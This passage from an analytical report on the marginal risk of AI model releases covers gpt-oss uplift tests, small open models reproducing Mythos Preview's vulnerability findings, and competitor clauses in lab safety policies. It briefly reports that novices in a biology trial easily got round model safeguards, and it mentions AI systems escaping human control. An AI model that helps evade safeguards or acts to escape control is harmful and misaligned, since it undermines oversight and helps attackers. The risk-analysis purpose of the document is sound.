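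OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" danger threshold in the company's framework. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model from another developer came close to the version trained on biology. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

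Epoch AI's general index is broadly consistent with this. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2, and a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released 11 days before gpt-oss scored 145.8. The closed model o3 scored 147.3. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the order of the three open models is uncertain, but gpt-oss-120b does not seem to have been a general advance over earlier open models.

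The comparison was cautious in one way, because OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had trained for harm with other models as their developers had released them. With the same extra training, the other models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have seemed to add less.

The comparison was less cautious about whether people could actually run the models. The Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-20b runs on a single consumer graphics card. Someone with a gaming computer and no budget might gain from the smaller model even if a larger one had long been public and did the job better. Comparing the highest scores does not measure that gain.

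A general ranking can also hide a difference in one skill. When a security researcher tested small models in April 2026 on an old flaw that Mythos Preview had found, gpt-oss-120b explained the flaw fully, whereas DeepSeek-R1 dismissed the essential point. This was one attempt at one problem and isn't evidence about biology, but it shows how a model with a lower general score can still add to what attackers could already do.

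OpenAI's tests also reflect the techniques known in August 2025. The weights will stay public as techniques improve, so people may later be able to make more dangerous versions of gpt-oss. OpenAI could not test for that, but comparing gpt-oss with other open models partly accounts for it, since new techniques would usually improve those models too.

### Could small models have found what Mythos found?

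In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. If small open-weight models could have found the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview would have done little to keep that ability from attackers.

Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, claimed within days that they could recover much of the same analysis, and followed this with a test of a simple automatic scanner in Fort, in *System Over Model*. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding flaws. Two other security companies published their own tests, in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) and Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. A researcher who blogs as clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*,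 later tried Fort's scanner on a larger amount of code. The tests differed greatly in how much the models had to search:

| Test | Models | Code they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | Eight small or cheap models, mostly open-weight | Only the faulty function, with an explanation of its context | All eight found the FreeBSD flaw; one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |
| Semgrep | Five larger models, mostly closed | The whole faulty file | No fully correct finding in 80 runs |
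| Vidoc Security | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both closed | The faulty file, which the model first divided into parts | Both found the FreeBSD flaw every time; only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw |
| Fort, second test | Three small open-weight models and three closed ones | The whole faulty file | The open-weight models found the FreeBSD flaw in six of nine runs |
| clearbluejar | Two small open-weight models | About 50 files, one of them faulty | Neither reported the FreeBSD flaw in its first run |

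In the first four tests, the experimenters told the models where to look. FreeBSD's core has roughly 35,000 files, so selecting the right function in advance eliminates most of the search. Semgrep adds that Fort's instructions came close to describing how the flaw worked. Fort acknowledges that the first test shows only that much of the reasoning is widely available once something has narrowed the search, not that open models can find and exploit such flaws by themselves.

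A model can also get a perfect score by calling everything faulty. After a reader raised this, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Three of the models reported a flaw every time in both versions, so their correct answers on the faulty version don't show that they could tell the two apart.

Semgrep's negative result has weaknesses too. Semgrep described two of its five models as open-source, but Epoch AI lists one of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through its developer's service. The setup also made a large difference. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the whole file, but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's runs after first dividing the file into parts. So, as Fort argues, some of what looks like a model's skill depends on the system people build around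 it.

Fort's second test was closer to a real search. The scanner went through all of FreeBSD's core without being told what to look for and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team examined the 30 or 40 most promising with the help of other AI tools. Some were real and previously unreported, and FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed one of them. The whole project cost less than $100. This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws in a large program, but the full scan used a small closed model from OpenAI, and experienced people chose which results to believe.

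The test by clearbluejar shows why that choice matters. Both open-weight models missed the FreeBSD flaw when they first scanned the 50 files. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps on the faulty file, one model caught the flaw in all 17 attempts and the other kept it in 11 of 14. But clearbluejar knew the flaw was there and which file to try again. Someone searching for unknown flaws would not know that a run had missed anything. One of the first scans also reported 30 flaws, of which only one was real, and it wasn't the one Mythos Preview had found. An extra automatic check reduced the 30 to five, which would save a reviewer a lot of time.

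These tests therefore support the claim that small open models can do a useful part of the search when skilled people direct them and check the results, but they don't show that the models were equivalent to Mythos Preview. For an attacker who has such people, Mythos Preview would have added less to the search than Anthropic's announcement suggested, while an attacker without them would have had much more to gain from a model that does the whole job.

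None of the tests produced a working attack from the flaws either, although Fort asked some models to describe how they would build one. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had clearly improved most at building attacks. Its advantage in finding flaws seemed to be mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which were serious.

Open models have also beaten Mythos at particular tasks. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model found more flaws of one common type than Mythos did, with fewer false alarms, for $4.29 a run. Semgrep warns that it scored Mythos by a different method, and that Mythos was set up to look for many types of flaw at once.

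In June 2026, restricting Mythos Preview still kept some capability from attackers, though probably not for much longer. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released that month, performed like closed models from the previous November to February. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in late June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap.

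### How a release changes the next comparison

Once a model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for assessing later models. OpenAI defended gpt-oss in August 2025 by comparing it with the open models already available. By April 2026, Fort was using gpt-oss as a comparison to argue that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than it seemed.

Suppose the first open-weight model that writes fluent Icelandic raises the number of frauds from 20 a year to 30. An equally good model released a month later adds none. The second model's marginal risk is correctly measured as zero, but only because the first was already available. If the first developer had kept its model closed and well guarded, the second model would have added the ten frauds. An assessor who looks only at the second model will judge its release harmless, and may miss that the harm was avoidable a month earlier. If each new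 model is slightly better than the last, risk accumulates in the same way, because each is compared with a baseline that already includes the earlier models.

A release also shows other developers that a skill is feasible, which makes investing in it less risky. They may not need to use the model to learn this. Few people had access to Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic published examples of specific flaws, and testers began trying to reproduce them within days.

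Even a closed model with perfect safeguards can therefore add risk. Suppose its success prompts another developer to release an open-weight equivalent after six months instead of nine. If the open model leads to 0.2 incidents a month, the closed one has added 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 incidents. An uplift trial would miss these because it measures only what people do with the model being tested.

If a developer withdraws a closed model, the baseline for later models may fall again. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its release keeps adding risk until the time when someone else would have released an equivalent. A release that adds 0.2 incidents a month adds 1.2 in total if an equivalent would have come out six months later, and 12 if it would have taken five years.

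## If we do not, someone else will

If a rival will release an equivalent model in six months, withholding a model prevents at most about six months of harm. If the rival's model is already out, withholding seems to prevent none. People have used this reasoning to defend selling arms and working in weapons laboratories, and some now apply it to AI. For a dangerous skill, this "replaceability argument" goes as follows:

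1. Another developer offers the same skill with weaker safeguards, or soon will.
2. Attackers who cannot use our model will use that one instead.
3. So withholding or guarding our model prevents no harm.
4. So we may release it, or lower its safeguards.

The first three steps make factual claims. The last is a moral conclusion, and someone could accept the other three and still reject it.

### Does a rival really offer the same skill?

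To rely on the first step, a company has to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival guards it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find out either reliably. Companies have trouble measuring even their own models. When Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still trying to determine whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only published test results and press releases, which can be exaggerated. It may also not know about some of the rival's safeguards, because companies keep some secret.

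A company that overestimates what a rival's model can do, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will conclude that it can safely lower its own safeguards. Safeguards take money and time, so a company has a commercial reason to make both mistakes.

The words "or soon will" cause a further problem. Suppose two companies have each finished a fluent Icelandic model but not released it. Each expects the other to release its model soon and decides that waiting is pointless, so both release. Both predictions come true, but only because both companies acted on them. If each had waited for the other to release first, neither model would have come out.

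### Would attackers switch?

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if a company is to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse, even when the two models are equally capable:

- Awareness: attackers know about the rival's less guarded model.
- Easy switching: they can move to it with little trouble.
- No complementarity: using both models gives them no more than using one.

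They question the first two conditions. Attackers may not know which model would help them most, and may use the most famous one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but someone used to a chatbot on a website may struggle to run an open-weight model. They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because two models often have different strengths.

Suppose one company guards its Icelandic model perfectly and another sells an equally fluent model with no safeguards. If every fraudster uses the unguarded model, there are 30 frauds a year, and removing the first company's safeguards adds none. But suppose two of the ten frauds AI adds would come from people who have never heard of the unguarded model or cannot get it to work. Then there are 28 frauds a year while the first company keeps its safeguards, and 30 if it removes them.

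The difference can be larger if the two models complement each other. For example, the unguarded model might write better letters, and the guarded one might be better at answering a suspicious victim. If fraudsters with both models succeed 4% of the time instead of 3%, removing the safeguards raises the number of frauds from 30 to 40 per 1,000 attempts, even though every fraudster already had an unguarded model.

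The argument is weaker for accidents, because the people harmed are not looking for a dangerous model. Suppose a rival with one million users has no safeguards against bad medical advice, and ten of those users (one in 100,000) come to serious harm. If a second company with three million users drops its safeguards, another 30 people come to harm at the same rate. Those 30 would not have switched to the rival in search of bad advice. Williams and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that worsen a user's mental health or assist a suicide attempt.

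They consider the argument even weaker for AI systems that escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second model with its own 1% chance roughly doubles the risk. Two escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous, such as by exchanging code.

So the third step, that safeguards prevent no harm, is most plausible for well-informed attackers who can easily get an equally good model. A company could reasonably make this claim about one skill and one type of attacker, but not about a whole model.

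### Competitor clauses

Several companies have written a version of the argument into their safety policies. OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers the case in which another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models in that area, on these conditions:

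- It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause mentions only adjusting safeguards. But the framework forbids releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, so lowering the safeguard requirements could make a release possible.

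The first condition addresses self-fulfilling predictions, at least on paper, since OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has done instead of guessing what it will do. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but does so only partly. If a careless rival blocks 10% of dangerous requests, a company that blocks 95% could go down to 11% and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies could then do the same. No company would fall below the worst one, but all of them could end up close to it. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and it depends on the company's own estimate of how many attackers would switch.

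Williams and colleagues describe this danger as letting the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. Small reductions could also add up, as with the series of Icelandic models. This could happen even if every company followed the clause correctly, because each company has to show only that its own change is not "meaningful".

OpenAI took a different course with Astra, its first model that might reach the Critical level. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. The announcement does not mention the competitor clause. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause, but it says the Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it.

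Google applies the argument more broadly and with fewer conditions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says some safeguards will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and what safeguards they have. If similar models have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by its own release "likely low".

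Google's remark is most convincing for theft. If four companies secure their models and a fifth leaves an equally good one unprotected, a capable thief will steal the fifth. The remark is much less convincing for accidents, since a company's safeguards protect its own users whatever other companies do. The framework seems to reflect some of this difference. It mentions other companies' public models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not in judging safeguards for models that could automate AI research or act against their developers' wishes. For protecting the weights from theft, it allows comparison with similar models in all these areas.

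It is unclear how far the law permits such comparisons. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their security against theft with that of open models, but is less clear about other safeguards.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception, and the wording stayed in the May 2025 policy. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures, because the added risk from Anthropic would then be "small". In return, it promised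 to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one applied to a rival that was merely "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so the company could act on a prediction.

Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, replaced the exception with a distinction between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone, now include security strong enough to resist theft by leading states.

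Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. Under the new one, it starts with a lower level and will raise it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The company also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but it did not lower any safeguards already in place.

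Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which participants acting separately do worse than they could by acting together. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

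Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in the announcement. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The announcement cites a RAND report that found its highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

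This goes further than the argument at the start of the section, that stopping would prevent no harm. Anthropic claims that stopping could make the world more dangerous, because a less careful developer would take its place. That can be true only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it, and if its progress does not push other developers to hurry.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the new policy doesn't require anything to be done before a model is released. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its arguments for safety are strong enough. Anthropic does promise to delay a model if necessary when the company is clearly ahead, and to match its competitors when all of them have strong safety measures. But the policy has no rule for when a close competitor has weaker safeguards, which thezvi considers the most likely case.

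The promise to delay also applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In April 2026, after thezvi's criticism, Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases the policy does not list. The current version says Anthropic would "strongly consider" such a pause but does not commit to one.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the update, then came to see it more favourably. They agree that the collective-action problem is real. They were less worried than others about losing the commitment to pause, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because the old exception had always made the commitment conditional. Keeping the exception would have given the company an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They think it is better to admit a constraint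 than to retain a promise nobody will follow. But a pause would have convincingly signalled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a published report will not get the same reaction. They also argue that a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation, since regulation is the usual solution.

### Three developers in a race

In a 2026 online exchange about how much risk one more developer adds, a critic of marginal risk argued that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, a tenth of it would still be unacceptable.

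Another participant replied with a calculation. Suppose there are three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each also has a 90% chance of failing to align its system, which means making it pursue goals that are safe for people. The first system built decides the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent dangerous ones from appearing later. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance of catastrophe is 90% of that, or about 89%.

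| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Any of the three could truthfully say that leaving the race would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points, but if all three left, it would fall by 89.3 points.

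The critic accepted the correction. The catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning it has several causes, each sufficient alone, so removing one may change nothing. The critic added that dividing the total risk by the number of developers works better when the risk is small. That is true if each system carries its own chance of disaster. With three systems at 1% each, the total is 2.97% and the third adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third. But if only the first system matters, a third developer adds little however small the risk is.

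The developers' chances of causing a disaster may also be linked. They use similar methods, so if one system turns out to be unsafe, the others probably will too. If three systems each had a 1% chance of disaster but would all fail together or not at all, the total risk would be 1%, and the second and third systems would add nothing to it.

The same calculation can test Anthropic's reason for staying in the race. Suppose the third developer is more careful and has only a 50% chance of failing at alignment, while the other two still have a 90% chance. If all three are equally likely to be first, each has a 33.1% chance of building the decisive system. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.331 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5), or about 76%. That is ten percentage points lower than with the two careless developers alone, so the third developer's marginal risk is negative.

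A small advantage in safety would not be enough, because the third developer's entry makes it more likely that somebody builds the system at all. To avoid adding risk, it has to get its failure rate below about 81%. At 80%, it would lower the total risk from 86.4% to 86.0%. But if competition from it made the other two hurry, and their failure rates rose from 90% to 95%, the total would be 89.3%. The argument for staying in the race therefore depends on how much safer the developer really is and how much it speeds up the others, both of which are very hard to measure.

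The critic also distinguished two kinds of coordination problem. If a project is so dangerous that no developer would want to be the only one running it, each would gladly stop if the others did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. Convincing evidence that the others have stopped may be enough to solve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant gains by continuing even if the others stop, so someone must enforce an agreement. Companies selling Icelandic models are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would profit from the other's withdrawal. Developers of a system that could kill everyone may be in a stag hunt, but only if they agree about the danger.

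### If it really makes no difference

Even if the argument's factual premise is true and withholding a model would prevent no harm, people still disagree about whether the developer may release it.

The critic in the online exchange compared AI developers to laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. Suppose a laboratory with poor security has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, then learns that another laboratory is equally careless. The other laboratory's carelessness does not make its own conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

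The comparisons with laboratories and airlines are good answers to the excuse that "everyone else does it", but they do not cover cases in which an act makes no difference. One careless laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them, so the second nearly doubles the danger. An airline also adds harm of its own, because its crashes kill its own passengers. Both examples are closer to AI accidents than to misuse by attackers who can switch models.

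The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". In one of his examples, 100 armed bandits enter a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a person is responsible for a share of such a harm, here a hundredth of the total, even when nobody could notice that share by itself.

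This is a reply to developers who each add a little risk, such as the ten who each added one fraud a year to the Icelandic total. It is not a complete reply to a developer with an exact substitute. A bandit who stays at home leaves one bean in each bowl, but the villagers gain nothing if another bandit is waiting to take those beans.

Derek Parfit discussed a case closer to this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither person made the victim worse off, because the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did harm. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by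 all acting differently.

The two companies with equally fluent Icelandic models are in this position, because withdrawing both models would prevent the ten added frauds but withdrawing only one would not. On Parfit's view, the companies cause the ten frauds together, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. A company that sells dictionaries is not part of the group, because the two model companies could have prevented the frauds without it.

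Someone who judges acts only by their consequences can object that this does not help one company decide what to do. If the other company will certainly continue, withdrawing saves no victim and takes a useful product from honest customers. Parfit's view explains why both companies are at fault and gives them a reason to seek an agreement, but it is less clear why one should act alone if an agreement is impossible.

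Other philosophers think that it matters who does the harm. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist named George who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes the work, but if he refuses, someone else will do it with more enthusiasm. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this left out something important, that George himself would be doing work he believes is wrong. George's situation resembles that of a careful developer who is told to stay in the race to keep out a reckless one. The example also shows that people can disagree about whether the developer should stay even when they accept all the predictions behind that advice.

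### What courts do with several sufficient causes

Courts have faced similar cases when deciding who pays compensation. Under the usual test in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened "but for" their conduct. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough, each can say that the house would have burned anyway. The owner would get nothing from either under this test, but American courts have generally held both liable.

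Williams and colleagues give an example with more defendants. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. At least four of the mines would have had to take precautions to prevent the disease, so each company could argue that its own failure made no difference. Courts in some places would still hold each of them liable.

In some real asbestos cases, the difficulty is missing evidence about the cause rather than more than one sufficient cause. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for workers who could not prove which of several employers had exposed them to the asbestos that caused their disease. An AI case could have the same problem, for example if nobody could establish which of several models a person had used to make a fake intimate image.

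Williams and colleagues suggest that companies could increase their liability by lowering safeguards to match a competitor, because a company that once guarded against a danger can hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable. They do not offer a full legal analysis, and a court would have to decide whether a developer is responsible at all for what criminals do with its model.

Even where courts hold every contributor liable, this does not show that one contributor could have prevented the harm. Courts have other reasons for the rule, such as compensating victims and discouraging carelessness. A developer can be justly liable for a share of a harm that it could not have prevented alone.

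### Dividing the total

If several developers share responsibility for a risk, the Shapley value could help determine how large each share is. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and it is a standard way to divide a total among people who produce it together. Each developer's share is the average amount they add to the risk on joining, taken over every order in which the developers could have joined.

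Suppose two models together create a 10% risk of some disaster. If either model is sufficient, whichever comes first adds ten percentage points and the other adds none. If both are necessary, perhaps because one designs a weapon and the other runs the equipment, the first adds none and the second adds ten. In both cases, each model adds an average of five points across the two possible orders.

| | Either model is sufficient | Both models are necessary |
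|---|---|---|
| Risk with one model | 10% | 0% |
| Risk with both models | 10% | 10% |
| Risk removed if one developer withdraws | 0 points | 10 points |
| Shapley value of each developer | 5 points | 5 points |

The Shapley values add up to the total risk of ten points in both cases. The effects of withdrawing add up to zero in the first case, as if nobody were responsible, and to 20 in the second, twice the total risk. Anyone dividing a compensation bill or the cost of a shared safety programme needs shares that add up to the whole.

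The method also divides up the 97 percentage points that the five equally good skills together added to a beginner's chance of completing a fraud. Each skill gets about 19 points, whatever order they arrived in. In the race between three equally careless developers, each developer gets about 30 of the 89 points, instead of 72 for the first and three for the last.

But the Shapley value can mislead a developer. Suppose a developer would withdraw its model if that removed at least three points of risk. If either model is sufficient, a developer relying on its Shapley value of five would withdraw, but this would remove no risk. Now suppose the developer would withdraw only to remove at least eight points. If both models are necessary, relying on the value of five would lead it to keep the model, although withdrawing it would remove all ten. A developer deciding alone needs to know how much risk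 it would remove by withdrawing alone. If the two developers can make an agreement, they should consider how much they would remove by both withdrawing, which is ten points in both cases.

The shares also depend on whom the analyst includes. Suppose either model is sufficient, but no disaster can happen without an attacker. If the analyst counts the attacker as a third participant, the attacker's share is about 6.7 points, and each developer's falls from 5 to about 1.7. The developers and anyone seeking compensation from them would therefore have good reason to argue about whom to include, even though the models and the danger are the same.

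## Are benefits held to the same test as harms?

A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model also has to consider what honest users would lose, and they have substitutes too. A tenant who uses the Icelandic model to write to a landlord could have hired a translator, just as a fraudster could. Subtracting the frauds that would have happened anyway, but not the letters that would have been written anyway, makes the model look better than it is, and doing the reverse makes it look worse.

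### Two double standards

Suppose a skill gives 100 units of benefit and 10 of harm, and 70% of each would have come about without it. The ratio of benefit to harm depends on what the analyst subtracts:

| What the analyst counts | Benefit | Harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Only what the skill adds | 30 | 3 | 10 to 1 |
| All the benefit, but only the added harm | 100 | 3 | 33 to 1 |
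| Only the added benefit, but all the harm | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 |

The last two ratios describe the same skill but differ by a factor of 11, which can reverse a decision. If the harm were 40 units instead of 10, a consistent analyst would find 2.5 units of benefit for each unit of harm. An analyst who subtracted only from the benefits would compare 30 units of benefit with 40 of harm and conclude that the skill does more harm than good.

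Counting everything on both sides is consistent, but it can still mislead. It gives the right ratio here only because the same share of benefit and harm was available elsewhere. In general,

added benefit ÷ added harm = (total benefit ÷ total harm) × (1 − b) ÷ (1 − h)

where b and h are the shares of the benefit and the harm that would have come about anyway. If b is 90% and h is 30%, the skill adds 10 units of benefit and 7 of harm, so the ratio is 1.4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the added amounts, because the decision cannot change the rest.

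People usually commit the first double standard by taking a figure for harm from one document and a figure for benefit from another. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google considers the risk added by a release "likely low" if similar public models have few safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* makes a more generous comparison for a benefit. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the team's own unpublished hypothesis. According to the article, having that insight at the start would have saved the team years.

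Applying the safety framework's standard would also mean asking whether another public model could have suggested the same hypothesis. Comparing two days with a decade also overstates the time saved, because the team spent much of that decade trying to prove the hypothesis, and a team that got the idea from Co-Scientist would still have to test it. Penadés already had the answer, so Co-Scientist could only have saved those years for a hypothetical team that did not. These points don't make the article wrong about what Co-Scientist did. But anyone who weighed those years against Google's "likely low" added risk would be using a world without AI as the baseline for the benefit and a world where AI is already widespread as the baseline for the harm.

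A 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues on open-weight models applies the test more to benefits than to harms. Kapoor and colleagues criticised it for not comparing the dangers with what attackers could already get elsewhere. But it did look for other ways to get the benefits, the "Alternative Methods for Pursuing Open-Source Objectives" of its title, such as letting outside researchers study a model without publishing its weights. The paper was mainly about more capable future models, whose dangers were hard to compare with anything. Even so, a reader who took both parts at face value would discount the benefits that are available by other means, but not the harms.

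The same test can still give different results for harms and benefits when a tool only lowers the price. A fraudster who saves 100 euros on a translator and changes nothing else does no additional harm, but a tenant who saves 100 euros is better off even if the letter is no better. If 700 of 1,000 tenants would otherwise have paid for a translator, the model has saved them 70,000 euros. An analyst who dismissed their letters as "available anyway" would miss that saving.

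### The parity argument

If the same test applies to both sides, evidence about one side may also be evidence about the other. The parity argument goes as follows:

1. A model helps honest researchers more than a search engine does.
2. Some malicious tasks need the same skills.
3. Malicious users can get the same help from the model.
4. Without the model, they would have roughly the same alternatives as honest researchers.
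5. So the model also helps malicious users more than a search engine does, and by about as much.

Holding benefits and harms to the same test is a problem for a developer who advertises a model as an expert colleague for biologists but says it gives attackers nothing beyond a textbook. It is equally a problem for a critic who thinks chatbots are useless to students but extremely useful to terrorists.

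The second premise has to be checked task by task. It is most plausible for finding software flaws, because an attacker and a maintainer start with the same work and differ only in what they do with the result. A model's success in teaching school mathematics is very weak evidence of its ability in virology.

Safeguards are supposed to make the third premise false. A developer whose safeguards reliably stop malicious users can claim large benefits and little added harm without contradiction. But most novices in the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues got round the safeguards easily. The third premise is usually true for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

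The fourth premise is the weakest, because honest researchers have colleagues, equipped laboratories and experts they can consult openly. An attacker may have none of these, and the two kinds of shortage have opposite effects. Suppose a project needs a workable plan and then someone able to carry it out:

| | Workable plan, without and with the model | Chance of carrying it out | Overall success, without and with | Added |
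|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with colleagues and a laboratory | 70%, 80% | 90% | 63%, 72% | 9 points |
| Attacker with neither | 20%, 80% | 5% | 1%, 4% | 3 points |
| Attacker with a laboratory but nobody to ask | 20%, 80% | 90% | 18%, 72% | 54 points |

The model multiplies both attackers' chances of success by four and the researcher's by only 1.14. But the researcher gains nine percentage points, while the attacker without a laboratory gains less than that and the attacker with one gains six times as much. A trial on ordinary researchers would measure the nine-point gain but could not show whether a particular attacker would gain more or less.

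There is some evidence for both effects. In the British government's tests, models were better than experts with doctorates at helping people find out why an experiment had failed. A student can ask a supervisor for that help, but an attacker who asks an expert risks exposure, so a model gives the attacker help they lacked. On the other hand, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that when AI speeds up the computational parts of research, the delays move to physical experiments and checking. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI is helping scientists less in the laboratory than in other parts of their research. Physical work that delays scientists with laboratories should delay attackers without them even more.

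Parity also works badly for rare, extreme harms. A model's total benefit is roughly the average gain multiplied by the number of users, so a good estimate of the average is very useful. But a catastrophe may depend on a handful of people. Suppose a million people use a model for laboratory work. It makes no difference to nearly all of them, but ten gain 54 points each, like the attacker in the last row of the table. Those gains raise the average success rate by about 0.0005 points, which no trial could detect. A random sample of 150 users would have about a 0.15% chance of including any of the ten.

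Averages can hide rare benefits as well as rare harms. A model that made no difference to most scientists but helped one of them discover an important drug would look useless in a trial. An analyst who worries about the few dangerous users a trial would miss should also allow for the few users who would make discoveries.

The model's mistakes also affect benefits and harms differently. Following bad advice may leave a patient worse off than if they had never asked, which reduces the total benefit, but it will probably cause an attacker to fail, which reduces the harm. If mistakes keep the average benefit low, that is therefore some reassurance about misuse, except by attackers who can recognise the mistakes or try again.

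### Patients, students and programmers

Trials of benefits use the same method as uplift trials in biology, so their results also depend on what the comparison group has.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The baseline was therefore the help that people have in practice.

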